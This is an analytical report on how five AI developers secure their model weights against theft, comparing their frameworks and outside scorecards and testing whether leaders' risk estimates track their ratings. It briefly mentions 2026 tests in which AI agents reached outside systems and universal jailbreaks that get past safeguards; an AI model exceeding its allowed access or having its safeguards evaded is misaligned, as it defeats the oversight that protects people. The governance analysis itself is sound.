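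Several companies have published accounts of how they met the commitments, but these are often vague. One company says it is "prioritizing cybersecurity safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased models", but offers no proof. The researchers prefer Anthropic's web page, which lists what the company has done on each promise, though they do not treat the page as proof that Anthropic kept its promises. They recommend that companies publish a report on each commitment, perhaps six months after signing. These reports would also help to show whether a promise changed what a company did. The researchers' scores cannot show this, because a company might have acted anyway. OpenAI, for example, might have built AccessManager without any promise to the White House.

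Wang and colleagues describe their study as a one-off, unlike the Future of Life Institute's index. Their September 2025 revision still uses evidence only up to the end of 2024, so the scores don't reflect the later release of Claude Opus 4 under Anthropic's higher security standard.

### The companies that never signed

xAI is not among the 16 companies. The Washington Times (2023) reported that Elon Musk launched it in July 2023, the month the first seven signed. It had not released a model when the next eight signed in September, which may explain its absence then. But Apple joined the following year and xAI did not. Wang and colleagues mention it only as one of the companies that made a separate set of safety commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024.

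This removes one of the two leaders who have put a number on the risk of catastrophe, leaving only Amodei. One estimate cannot show whether scores rise with leaders' fears. In the study, Anthropic shares the top score for weight security with OpenAI and Microsoft, if Palantir's default points are left out. Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai did not sign the promise either, so the study covers only four of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index.

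xAI would probably have scored badly, because its 2025 framework made only a general claim about security, and Wang and colleagues gave no credit for claims of that kind.

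## What five developers promise and disclose about weight security

To judge a company's claim that it protects its model weights, readers need to know which attackers it expects to stop, which it leaves out, what would make it strengthen its protection, and whether anyone outside has checked. Anthropic and Google DeepMind answer most of these questions in long public documents, which are useful for testing the ratings. The evidence on OpenAI, xAI and Meta is thinner and comes mostly from outside assessors.

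These claims became important in 2025. Until that spring, developers said their models lacked dangerous capabilities, so the theft of one would have done little harm. By August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said their most powerful models might help extremists make biological weapons, as Stein-Perlman recounted in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. A company that says this has to prevent both misuse of the model through its API and theft of the weights.

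### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It activated ASL-3 when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. ASL numbers do not match RAND's security levels, and Stein-Perlman considers ASL-4 roughly equivalent to SL5.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that a model needs ASL-3 protections once it can significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 could do this, but the model did so much better than its predecessor in tests that the company could no longer rule it out. Anthropic adopted the protections as a precaution and said it might drop them if further testing showed they were unnecessary.

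The standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It covers politically motivated hackers, criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, ordinary employees, and states that attack many targets at once with known methods. It excludes states that specifically target Anthropic and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from undiscovered software flaws. The required protection is close to RAND's SL3 against outsiders but weaker against insiders, because Anthropic also excludes the employees best placed to steal the weights.

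To meet the standard, the company added more than 100 security controls. One requires an employee who needs the weights to log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission then expires automatically, so a thief who takes over one employee's account is less likely to reach the weights.

Another control limits how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If a model's weights filled two terabytes and the company would notice an outflow of more than 10 gigabytes a day, a thief who stayed under that limit would need at least 200 days to copy them. Anthropic called the control preliminary and did not publish its real limits. It expected to make stealing the weights unnoticed very difficult, but had not yet done so. RAND wants hardware to enforce such limits at SL4, so Anthropic was already working on the kind of measure that belongs to the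 next level up.

The standard anticipated that 5 to 10 per cent of employees would have to work on security. Anthropic reported 5.2 per cent, including "security-adjacent" roles. Outsiders can't check how the company counted, but the figure gives a rough idea of how much it spends on security, which a list of controls doesn't.

Outside auditors reviewed the initial design of Anthropic's controls and, by the company's account, suggested important improvements. Anthropic did not name the auditors or publish their findings. It also pays specialists to attack its systems and holds general security certificates such as ISO 27001. These certificates mainly show that a company manages security systematically, not that it could stop a professional gang from stealing the weights.

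Anthropic has also made at least one basic security mistake. In late March 2026, security researchers found nearly 3,000 of its unpublished files open to anyone with the right web address, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. The files came from a web content management system, so the lapse is weak evidence about the security of the servers that hold the weights. The 2026 tests in which AI agents reached outside systems were a separate failure, because they concerned what a model did, not who could copy it.

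### The employees Anthropic left out

Anthropic changed its rule on insiders on 14 May 2025. It announced the ASL-3 protections on 22 May, according to *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025). The old rule excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new one excludes all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders.

Anthropic counts employees as sophisticated insiders if they have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or can request temporary access, even if they know little about hacking. The standard still covers all other employees, but they are the least able to steal the weights.

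SaferAI marked Anthropic down partly for not justifying the change, but the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a short justification. Anthropic argues that the danger from weapons comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thinks this is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, than through theft. It adds that relatively few employees might be able to steal the weights, so they do not significantly affect the risk.

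The argument is incomplete because one employee could steal the weights and post them online, which would give large numbers of people the unguarded access that worries Anthropic. The size of the group matters less than whether anyone in it would do this. The group may not be small either, if Dean's assumption of about 1,000 people at a leading developer is right.

Stein-Perlman also objected that many outsiders can hack an employee, so a company vulnerable to many of its own employees is also vulnerable to many outsiders. He presumed that Anthropic changed the rule because it could not meet the old one. The timing fits his suspicion, though Anthropic has not given that reason.

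Anthropic requires a second person's approval for anyone who needs the weights, including employees who are not among the threats its standard covers. It also lists hacked laptops and stolen passwords among the attacks it prepares for. So it probably has some protection against these employees, but it no longer promises that this protection is good enough.

In October 2024 Anthropic published a non-binding description of its future ASL-3 safeguards. It intended to remove lasting, high-privilege access to the weights, divide up sensitive material so that no employee could reach too much of it, and have outside testers simulate attacks by insiders. The company's definition of a sophisticated insider, written seven months later, still mentions people with lasting access. This suggests, but does not prove, that some employees still had such access when the standard took effect.

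### What Anthropic promises alone in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and revised it four more times by July. When it announced the rewrite, Anthropic said that ASL-3 had proved feasible. For more dangerous models, the policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every developer should do. The table shows the parts of the July version that relate to theft.

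| What a model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic training to make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections or improve on them | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Security roughly at SL4 |
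| Automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, including in AI | Ambitious security research, and central logs of AI development that software searches for threats | Security roughly at SL4, with controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

Anthropic's own plan keeps security at about the ASL-3 level for known and new weapons. For automated research, the company promises to work on stronger security but does not commit to achieving it. It says it cannot commit on its own to the industry-wide recommendations, because if a careful developer paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

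This replaced a stronger promise, under which Anthropic was to pause if it could not put the required protections in place in time. Stein-Perlman noted in 2025 that Anthropic was the only company to say it wanted to protect against states, but he did not think the promise credible without more of a plan. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, which studies AI governance, points out that the company did not lower any protection it already had.

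In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi found the split hard to defend. He argued that if the recommendations describe what it would take to keep the world safe, then anything less from Anthropic is by definition insufficient. He would have expected the company to try very hard to meet its own recommendations, but did not think the policy would make it do so.

Anthropic's reasoning about rivals is strongest for pausing, because a company that stops work loses its lead and gains little safety if others carry on. By contrast, a company can improve security while it continues to build models. But strong security also slows research and costs money, and it achieves less if a thief can steal an equally good model from a rival. The case for improving security alone is therefore strongest when a company is clearly ahead, because no rival then has an equally good model to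 steal.

Under its policy, Anthropic will delay development if it has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one. The delay ends when Anthropic can make a strong case that the danger is contained, or when it thinks it no longer has a significant lead. If a rival has a clearly better protection that Anthropic could adopt for about the same effort or cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it. The company admits that it will often lack the information to know whether these rules apply. This is especially likely for weight security, since rivals rarely disclose theirs.

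Even Anthropic's recommendation is modest by RAND's standard. Anthropic says that once AI can automate research, theft of a model should not significantly raise the risk of catastrophic harm, even from users backed by the most powerful states. It thinks this would probably require SL4. But SL4 is not meant to stop those states' top-priority operations, and a model that could automate AI research would be an obvious target for such an operation.

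By April 2026 Anthropic had launched the "moonshot" research projects on stronger security that it had set as a goal. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says that the company chose two. Anthropic has redacted parts of the roadmap's public version, partly to avoid helping attackers. It describes the roadmap's goals as public targets that it will grade itself against, not hard commitments.

Anthropic has also promised more outside review. It will publish a risk report every three to six months, describing its security measures and how well they work. The first report has about a page on notable security controls. If a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits important information, outside reviewers must examine a nearly unredacted copy. These reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish their disagreements. Until a model reaches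 that threshold, outside review is optional unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, asks for it. Anthropic also commissions a yearly outside check on whether it followed its procedures, but that check does not cover whether its security is effective.

### Google DeepMind's recommended levels

Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale directly. In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, published in April, the company recommends a security level for each dangerous capability:

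- SL2+ for models that greatly help with weapons of mass destruction, serious cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation;
- SL3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI progress;
- SL4 for models that can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost.

Google added its own level, SL2+, which supplements RAND's SL2 with measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state. Google's examples include a team dedicated to insider risk, background checks for staff with sensitive access, and a team that hunts for intruders around the clock. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop much the same attackers.

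Google and Anthropic differ in how they guard against employees who act alone. Google lists measures to prevent this at SL3, not SL2+, while Anthropic already requires a second person's approval for access to the weights of models that might help with weapons. Anthropic is stricter here on paper, although Google says its actual security may commonly exceed the levels it recommends. Google is stricter in another way, because it does not exclude employees who can reach the weights.

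Google weighs the benefits of stronger security against its drawbacks. It thinks the people who would gain most from a model's help with weapons are unlikely to be skilled enough to steal one. It accepts that well-resourced states might want a model that is good at cyberattacks, but says that defenders could adapt and that stronger security would slow innovation too much. For fully automated research, however, it recommends exceptional security despite the drawbacks.

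The argument about weapons covers only whether extremists could themselves steal the weights. Stein-Perlman pointed out that more skilled thieves could take them first, then sell them, publish them or store them carelessly. He thought companies avoided discussing this possibility. He also thought SL3 was the right security level for 2025 models, because a criminal gang could steal one and spread it.

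Google DeepMind adopts the goals and principles of RAND's security levels but not the concrete measures. It has a reasonable excuse, since RAND says its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. But this leaves outsiders with nothing specific to check. Google might describe a system as SL3 without having the two independent security layers that RAND lists for that level.

Google's security levels are also recommendations for the whole field, and Google says they would do little good if only one company followed them. It allows itself to go ahead with a model that lacks the recommended level if it judges the security adequate for other reasons, such as that the model is at least as well protected as comparable models elsewhere, or that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. If every developer relied on the comparison with other models, each could point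 to the others and none would have to improve.

In August 2025 Google said it had SL2 in place for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a model that might have had dangerous capabilities. Google gave no evidence, but Stein-Perlman found the claim entirely credible, though he thought the level was too low. In April 2026 Google raised the level its framework recommends for such models to SL2+. This partly answers his criticism, but recommending a level is not the same as saying the company has reached it.

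Google says it subjects its security infrastructure to penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in. It does not say in the framework who does the testing or what they found. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute urged Google DeepMind to set up an independent audit.

### OpenAI's controls without named attackers

OpenAI sets protections for models at two levels of danger, High and Critical. As Stein-Perlman understands it, a High model in biology would significantly help novices and a Critical one would help experts. OpenAI applied its safeguards for High models to ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 and to GPT-5 in August. It said it had "sufficiently minimized" the risk but did not say which attackers its security would stop, and Stein-Perlman thought it offered nothing substantive on the subject.

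SaferAI credited OpenAI with describing several of its controls, as did Wang and colleagues. But without knowing which attackers those controls are meant to stop, a reader cannot place the company on RAND's scale.

OpenAI has committed to regular security audits by third parties. This is a better promise than Google's, because Google does not say that its testers come from outside the company. The promise's value to the public depends on what OpenAI reveals about the results. An auditor who checks whether staff follow the rules learns much less about the risk of theft than one who spends months trying to steal the weights.

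OpenAI also reserves the right to lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous system without comparable ones. It has set more conditions on this than Google or Anthropic had in 2025. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has done so, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions make sense for misuse through an API, because anyone can test how easily a rival's model gives harmful answers. They are harder to apply to theft, because OpenAI cannot easily find out how well another company guards its weights.

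In 2025, OpenAI had said it would write a stricter security standard than its existing one, but had not yet done so. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute asked it to make its danger thresholds measurable and enforceable by outsiders, and to commit to notifying the authorities when a model crosses one. These assessments all predate GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, so they don't show how well the company protects that model's weights.

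### xAI's broad claim

xAI made its main claim in August 2025, after saying that its Grok 4 model might have dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry. According to Stein-Perlman, it said that its security could stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models.

Read literally, xAI's claim is broader than Anthropic's. It covers the ten or so most capable non-state groups, which Anthropic excludes. It may also cover xAI's own engineers, since an employee who steals the weights to sell them is a motivated non-state actor. Anthropic made its claim in a long document that lists its main controls, while Stein-Perlman found that xAI offered no justification.

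He called the claim very implausible because few technology companies are that secure, even Google does not claim to be, and xAI had shown nothing to suggest its security would be better than its competitors'. He added that on the day xAI made the claim, the press reported that it had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of users' conversations with Grok. A company may protect its weights well even if it protects conversations badly, but the accident hardly supports a claim of unusual competence.

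xAI had no clause allowing it to lower its safeguards if rivals did. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the company had made few commitments that it would need to escape. It also had no plan for stronger security as its models improved, and did not mention defending itself against states.

The Future of Life Institute reported that by July 2026 xAI was one of the five developers that had published and updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. But the institute considered the danger thresholds in xAI's framework "effectively non-binding", so they cannot reliably trigger better protection for the weights. xAI's August 2025 claim remains the most specific one known from outside assessments.

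### Meta after Muse Spark

For years Meta published the weights of its leading Llama models, so no one had a reason to steal them after release. Meta kept the weights of Muse Spark, its 2026 model, private. They remain worth stealing for as long as the model is competitive, so Meta now needs the same kind of protection as the other four companies.

Meta also issued a new safety framework in April 2026. In its July edition, the Future of Life Institute credited Meta with giving more detail on identifying risks and how they could lead to harm. The institute did not mention any progress on protecting the weights, and its main recommendations included setting up a way to audit the framework. It noted that Meta pays outsiders who report flaws connected with catastrophic risks, which is a form of outside check but depends on what people happen to look for.

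SaferAI assessed an earlier version and found little in it about containment measures. Neither assessment makes clear which attackers Meta expects to stop. Meta may still have good security, since it has long experience protecting the data of billions of users. It has had less reason than the other developers to describe its security, because it publicly released its best weights until 2026.

### Anthropic and xAI compared

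The table shows the five companies' positions. The entries for OpenAI and xAI on attackers and triggers date from August 2025, because no later outside assessment covers these points.

| Company | Attackers it claims or aims to stop | Attackers it leaves out | What triggers stronger protection | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Criminals, corporate spies, employees without access to systems that process the weights | States that target it, the strongest non-state groups, employees with access | Help with weapons triggers ASL-3, and automated research triggers further security research | Audits of the initial design, testers, general certificates, and reviewers for some future reports |
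| Google DeepMind | At SL2+, insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers | States, below SL4 | Specific capabilities, up to SL4 for fully automated research | Penetration testing, with no outside tester named |
| OpenAI | None named | None named | High capability, with a stricter standard still to come | Regular third-party audits promised |
| xAI | Any "motivated non-state actor" | States, by implication | No plan for stronger security | None cited in support of its claim |
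| Meta | Unclear from outside assessments | Unclear from outside assessments | Unclear from outside assessments | Rewards for reporting flaws, but no audit of its framework |

Anthropic and xAI are the most useful pair to compare because their leaders, Amodei and Musk, both put the chance of catastrophe in double digits. Neither company has unilaterally promised to stop a state determined to steal its weights. Anthropic cites its rivals' behaviour as the reason, while xAI has not publicly addressed the question. If fear of catastrophe made leaders pay for protection regardless of what rivals did, these two companies should have made that promise.

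Below that level, Anthropic and xAI differ a great deal. Anthropic has disclosed which attackers its security is meant to stop, named the main controls, and reported the share of its staff who work on security. It also published its most damaging exception, the one for employees with access. xAI made a broader claim with no exceptions and no support, so it would come first in a ranking based on the attackers each company claims to stop.

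Some of this difference may be in what the companies disclose, since xAI could have good security that it prefers not to discuss. But xAI chose to make a claim, and it could have supported that claim in general terms, as Anthropic did, without helping a thief. Anthropic is probably better protected, although the public evidence does not show by how much.

Their leaders' estimates do little to explain the gap. Amodei's 25 per cent is only slightly above the top of Musk's range, and Musk has been warning about AI for longer. Google DeepMind, whose chief executive has given no figure, has published a far more detailed plan for protecting its weights than xAI has.

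## Whether ratings rise with leaders' estimates

Anthropic and xAI alone cannot show whether ratings rise with leaders' fears, so this test uses all five usable companies. Across them, the rank correlation between leaders' concern and the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 scores is 0.3 or 0.4, depending on whether OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's leader counts as more worried. If the scores were unrelated to leaders' concern, a correlation of at least 0.3 would occur by chance about a third of the time, and one of at least 0.4 about a quarter of the time. The correlation also depends heavily on xAI, and ratings that measure security more directly mostly give weaker results.

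### Choosing the companies

The Future of Life Institute rated nine developers in July 2026. Four of them (DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral) publish the weights of most of their main models. Anyone can download those weights, so weak protection against theft at these companies doesn't show how much their leaders fear catastrophe. Mistral's leaders play down the danger, and the other three companies' leaders have said too little, or nothing that can be converted into a level of concern. That leaves Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to compare.

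Meta is a borderline case because it has kept its best weights private only since Muse Spark in 2026. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 edition were still asking it to be more cautious about releasing weights. Meta therefore belongs in a comparison that uses the July 2026 scores, but fits less well in those that use older ratings. Including it in all of them makes the results comparable, and affects the answer a good deal because Meta's leader is the least worried of the five.

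### Ordering leaders by tone

Only Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have given a numerical estimate. With two points, the correlation is +1 if the leader with the higher estimate runs the higher-rated company and otherwise −1, however small the gaps. Anthropic outscores xAI in every rating that covers both, and Amodei's 25 per cent is above Musk's range of 10 to 20 per cent, so the correlation is +1 each time. But Musk attached a deadline to one of his estimates and Amodei did not. If Amodei's 25 per cent covers fifty years, Musk's estimate is higher per year, and on that basis every correlation becomes −1.

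Comparing all five companies requires ranking leaders by the tone of their statements. Amodei ranks first and Musk second because only they have double-digit estimates. Mark Zuckerberg ranks last because he has treated some of the dangers as theoretical.

Demis Hassabis and Sam Altman are harder to rank by how worried they are. Hassabis has sounded more worried than Altman in recent years, but Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, probably has more say over the budget and sounds calmer. Leaders at both companies also moved towards restraint in 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development of the most advanced AI, and Hassabis said he would support a pause. Each attached heavy conditions, including that other companies stop at the same time. Because the ranking is uncertain, the calculations below use both orders.

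### The calculation for July 2026

A rank correlation compares each company's place in one list with its place in another. In the table, Google DeepMind ranks ahead of OpenAI in concern.

| Company | Place by leader's concern | Score, July 2026 | Place by score | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 2.66 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 2 | 0.65 | 5 | −3 | 9 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 2.01 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
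| OpenAI | 4 | 2.28 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Meta | 5 | 1.32 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 14. The standard formula, Spearman's, multiplies that sum by 6, divides by n × (n² − 1), where n is the number of companies, and subtracts the result from 1:

**1 − (6 × 14) / (5 × 24) = 1 − 84/120 = 0.3**

If OpenAI ranks ahead of Google DeepMind, OpenAI's difference shrinks from two places to one and Google DeepMind's grows from none to one. The sum of the squared differences falls to 12, which gives a correlation of 0.4. The correlation ranges from −1 for exactly reversed lists to 1 for identical lists.

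With only five companies, a correlation of 0.3 or 0.4 is not statistically significant. A one-sided test at the usual 5 per cent level, which asks only whether the ratings rise with concern, needs a correlation of at least 0.9. If the ratings were unrelated to concern, all 120 possible orders of the companies would be equally likely. Only five of them, or 4.2 per cent, would give a correlation of 0.9 or more. These are the order of concern itself and the four orders that swap one pair of neighbours in it. At 0.8, the next step down, the share is 6.7 per cent.

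A real but moderate link would usually fail this test, so the July figures don't prove that leaders' fears have no effect.

Defensible changes to the order of leaders by concern affect the correlation almost as much as the choice of rating does. Ranking Musk as more concerned than Amodei lowers the July correlation to −0.1 or 0. Using Paul Christiano's estimate for OpenAI would put the company first and raise the correlation to 0.6, although Christiano, a safety researcher, joined OpenAI's board after the July edition came out.

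The correlation also depends on which companies are included. Adding Mistral in last place by concern gives 0.6 or 0.66, because Mistral also has the lowest score. Even this favourable choice falls short of the roughly 0.83 needed to pass the same test with six companies. Without Meta, the July correlation is 0.2 or 0.4.

### How xAI changes the result

In December 2025 the correlation between the five companies' scores and their leaders' estimates was 0.6 or 0.7, twice or nearly twice the July figure. The only change in rank among the five was that xAI and Meta swapped fourth and fifth place. Axios reported that in the full list, xAI fell from fourth to seventh and Meta rose from sixth to fourth.

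The swap raised the squared difference by 5 for xAI and by 1 for Meta. Adding 6 to the sum lowers the correlation by 6 × 6 / 120, or 0.3, which accounts for the whole change. Musk's stated estimate had not changed. In July 2026 he did not disown his range of 10 to 20 per cent, and he gave his lower figure of about 10 per cent that September, after the scores were out.

xAI's lower rating also doesn't show that it protected its weights less well. Its letter grades fell most in Governance & Accountability, from D to F, and Information Sharing, from C to D. These two drops account for about three-quarters of the points it lost, if points are calculated from the letter grades. Its grade for Safety Frameworks, the only domain that covers containment, fell only from D+ to D.

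Part of xAI's fall may have a simpler cause. xAI answered the Future of Life Institute's survey for the December edition but not for the July edition, while Meta did the reverse. The survey covers whistleblowing, the subject of most of the governance indicators, and answering it earns credit under Information Sharing. A company that stops replying can therefore lose points in both domains, which are the two where xAI lost most. Meta's grades rose in both, by one step in governance and two in Information Sharing.

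The correlation is steadier for the Safety Frameworks grades alone. In December the reviewers gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ each, and xAI and Meta a D+ each, which gives a correlation of 0.29 under either ranking of the leaders' concern. In July the correlation for this domain was 0.3 or 0.4, depending on the ranking. So the apparent weakening of the link between December and July came from domains that have little to do with protecting models.

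Without xAI, the pattern looks strong. The rank correlation for the other four companies is 0.8 or 1.0 in both editions. A correlation of 1.0 would be significant at the 5 per cent level if a single order of concern had been chosen in advance, because only one of the 24 possible orders of four companies matches perfectly. But with two orders allowed, the chance that one of them fits perfectly is 2 in 24, or 8.3 per cent.

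A worse problem is that xAI would be dropped because of its rating, which is the outcome being studied. xAI is one of the best test cases available because Musk has estimated the probability of catastrophe, controls his company and has warned about AI for longer than the other leaders. Without xAI, Amodei is the only leader with a numerical estimate, and the other three can be ranked only by the tone of their statements.

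If Musk ranks second by concern, xAI's last place in the ratings limits the correlation to at most 0.4, however well the other four companies fit. OpenAI's scoring above Google DeepMind weakens the correlation in one order of concern, but only by 0.1. Most of the July result is therefore due to xAI's last place.

### The other ratings

The table repeats the calculation for the other scorecards. Tied companies each get the average of the ranks they share, and each figure is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. Each cell gives two results, the first with Google DeepMind's leaders ranked as more concerned than OpenAI's and the second with that order reversed.

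| Rating | Evidence from | All five companies | Without xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, overall | July 2026 edition | 0.3 or 0.4 | 0.8 or 1.0 |
| Future of Life Institute, overall | December 2025 edition | 0.6 or 0.7 | 0.8 or 1.0 |
| AI Lab Watch, security | July 2025 | 0.45 or 0.11 | 0.74 or 0.21 |
| SaferAI, overall | Frameworks up to 2025 | 0.1 or 0.3 | 0.4 or 0.8 |
| SaferAI, containment measures | Frameworks up to 2025 | 0.15 or 0.31 | 0.63 or 0.95 |
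| SaferAI, containment thresholds | Frameworks up to 2025 | −0.1 or −0.5 | 0 or −0.6 |
| White House promise, weight security | End of 2024 | xAI not rated | 0.63 or 0.95 |

None of the results for all five companies reaches 0.9. Most are positive, but the seven rows are not independent tests, because the scorecards draw on many of the same public documents, and the Future of Life Institute took its Safety Frameworks indicators from SaferAI.

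AI Lab Watch's security scores are the closest in subject to model-weight security against the strongest attackers. Stein-Perlman adjusted several other scores before he stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, such as raising OpenAI's for misuse prevention from 5 to 9 per cent, but the security scores stayed the same. The correlation depends on the gap between Google DeepMind's 5 per cent and Anthropic's 3. If Anthropic had scored just above Google DeepMind, the correlation figures would be 0.67 and 0.45 instead of 0.45 and 0.11.

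Stelling and colleagues scored Meta's published framework one point higher overall than Google DeepMind's, reversing the order in the other ratings. They attribute this to Meta's firmer commitments on modelling risks and on monitoring after release, and to Google's heavier use of phrases that leave it discretion. This lowers the correlation between leaders' estimates and ratings, because Meta, whose leader is the least worried, moves up.

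The containment thresholds row is the only one with a negative correlation across all five companies. Google DeepMind ranks first and OpenAI last. Meta ranks second, partly because its framework restricts access to its most dangerous models to a small number of experts. It ranks above Anthropic, which had not yet set a security threshold for its next level of danger, ASL-4. On this measure, whether a company wrote down a clear security target seems unrelated to how worried its leader was.

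The study by Wang and colleagues cannot include xAI, which never made the promise to the White House, so its figures should be compared with the others in the last column. The study's figures are high, at 0.63 or 0.95, but fragile because they rest on only three indicators. Google got its point for limited access on a generous reading, and without that point the figures would be 0.45 and 0.89. Most of the agreement comes from Meta's score of zero, which covers a period when its flagship weights were public anyway.

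### Other explanations for the ranking

Even a strong correlation would leave open what caused it. The companies differ in several other ways that could affect their ratings.

Money may explain part of the ranking. RAND thought that if AI improved quickly, adequate security would need investment well beyond 2024 levels, which favours companies that can afford it. But Meta, one of the richest companies in the world, has usually ranked near the bottom of these five. Lack of staff fits xAI's low position better, since the company started only in 2023 and the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there.

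It's unclear whether an analyst should adjust for this difference. Leaders partly choose how many people their company assigns to safety, and that choice is one of the main ways their fear could improve security. Adjusting for staffing would remove some of the effect the comparison is meant to measure.

Another explanation is how dangerous the companies' current models are. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, four of the five had said by August 2025 that their best models might have dangerous biological capabilities; Meta is not on its list. That gave the four an immediate reason to protect their weights, whatever their leaders thought about the far future.

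If the four companies tie for most dangerous models and Meta comes last, the correlation with the December 2025 scores is 0.71, as high as the best result from ranking leaders by concern. With the July 2026 scores it is 0.35, between the two results for concern. This ranking uses only one yes-or-no fact about the models, yet it matches the scores as well as the ranking of leaders does.

The timing of Anthropic's decisions also favours this explanation. The company turned on its ASL-3 protections when tests of Claude Opus 4 could no longer rule out a danger, not when Amodei changed his estimate. But a less worried company might have waited for proof, or might never have written a rule that tied security to test results. If so, the two explanations overlap, because fear shaped the rule and the model's test results triggered the protections.

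Google's high marks may partly reflect its infrastructure. It had decades of practice in protecting valuable systems before language models existed, so it could be well ahead on security regardless of Hassabis's concern. That advantage could hide a link between leaders' concern and security as easily as create the appearance of one. Without Google, the correlation between leaders' estimates and AI Lab Watch's security scores rises to 0.77, but it then depends entirely on Anthropic's score of 3 per cent, as the other three developers score zero. General experience is also a weak predictor, since Meta has plenty of it without earning similar marks.

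A commercial motive would work in much the same way. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the American think tank Institute for Progress, Nevo grants that AI companies have strong reasons to protect their intellectual property but argues that market forces will not be enough. If he is right, companies with valuable private weights will secure them up to a point whatever their leaders believe. That would explain, regardless of Zuckerberg's views, why Meta had poor results before 2026, while it was giving its weights away.

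The leader's control over the company should also matter, because a worried leader who doesn't control the budget can do little. Musk and Zuckerberg firmly control their companies, while Amodei shares control with his co-founders and Hassabis depends on Google. If control made stated fears more effective, the effect should be clearest at xAI, but it is weakest there of the five companies. Musk also runs other large companies, so he may give xAI's security little attention, but that would be another reason to doubt that his estimate is a good guide to what xAI does.

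Finally, leaders may disagree about how much of the danger comes from theft. Suppose Musk puts the overall chance of catastrophe at 15 per cent but thinks theft is involved in only 2 per cent of cases, because he mainly fears AI that turns on people by itself. His estimate of the chance of a catastrophe involving theft is then 0.3 per cent. Zuckerberg might put the overall chance at 1 per cent but attribute half of it to an adversarial government with a stolen model, which comes to 0.5 per cent. Zuckerberg would then have the stronger motive to protect weights, and the theory would predict Meta's place above xAI in July.

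The figures are invented, and neither man's public statements establish the real ones. This explanation can reconcile almost any ranking with a link between leaders' estimates and ratings, because some set of views about theft will always fit. It therefore deserves little weight until leaders state such views before the ratings appear.

### The case for a link and the case against it

The argument for a link starts with the most and least worried leaders. Amodei has the highest estimate, and Anthropic ranks first or ties for first on most of the measures, including the overall scores in both editions of the index. Zuckerberg sounds the least worried, and Meta ranked fourth or fifth in both. Without xAI, the companies in between are also mostly in the order a link would predict. On this view, one exception among five companies does not refute a tendency, and xAI is an exception for its own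 reasons, such as its youth, its owner's divided attention and its failure to answer one survey.

Supporters can also point to evidence the rankings leave out. Anthropic has published the share of its staff who work on security and the kinds of thief it does not promise to stop. A company that only wanted good marks would have had little reason to publish those limits, so doing so looks more like the behaviour of people who take the threat seriously.

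The ratings of xAI and OpenAI are evidence against a link with leaders' estimates. Musk and Amodei have given similar estimates of the risk of catastrophe, but xAI and Anthropic are as far apart as any two of the five companies in the July edition. Altman calls the odds of AI wiping out humanity "very low", yet OpenAI ties with Anthropic for the best score among the five on containment measures in SaferAI's ratings and on weight security in the White House study.

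xAI's record also includes a choice that is hard to blame on youth or on an unanswered survey. According to Stelling and colleagues, the company's draft safety framework set specific capability thresholds. It released Grok 4 in July 2025, and the model's results in tests of hacking ability were above the thresholds in the draft. The final framework, published that August, no longer contained them. The sequence doesn't prove that xAI removed the thresholds because its model had crossed them, but a leader who put the risk of catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent had the authority to keep them.

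In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute reported that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Z.ai had begun to speak more explicitly about existential risks, but that this had not yet led to quantitative safety plans or credible ways of monitoring and controlling their systems. The finding concerns safety in general, not theft. But because it compares the same companies over time, it avoids many of the differences in size, age and infrastructure that complicate comparisons between companies.

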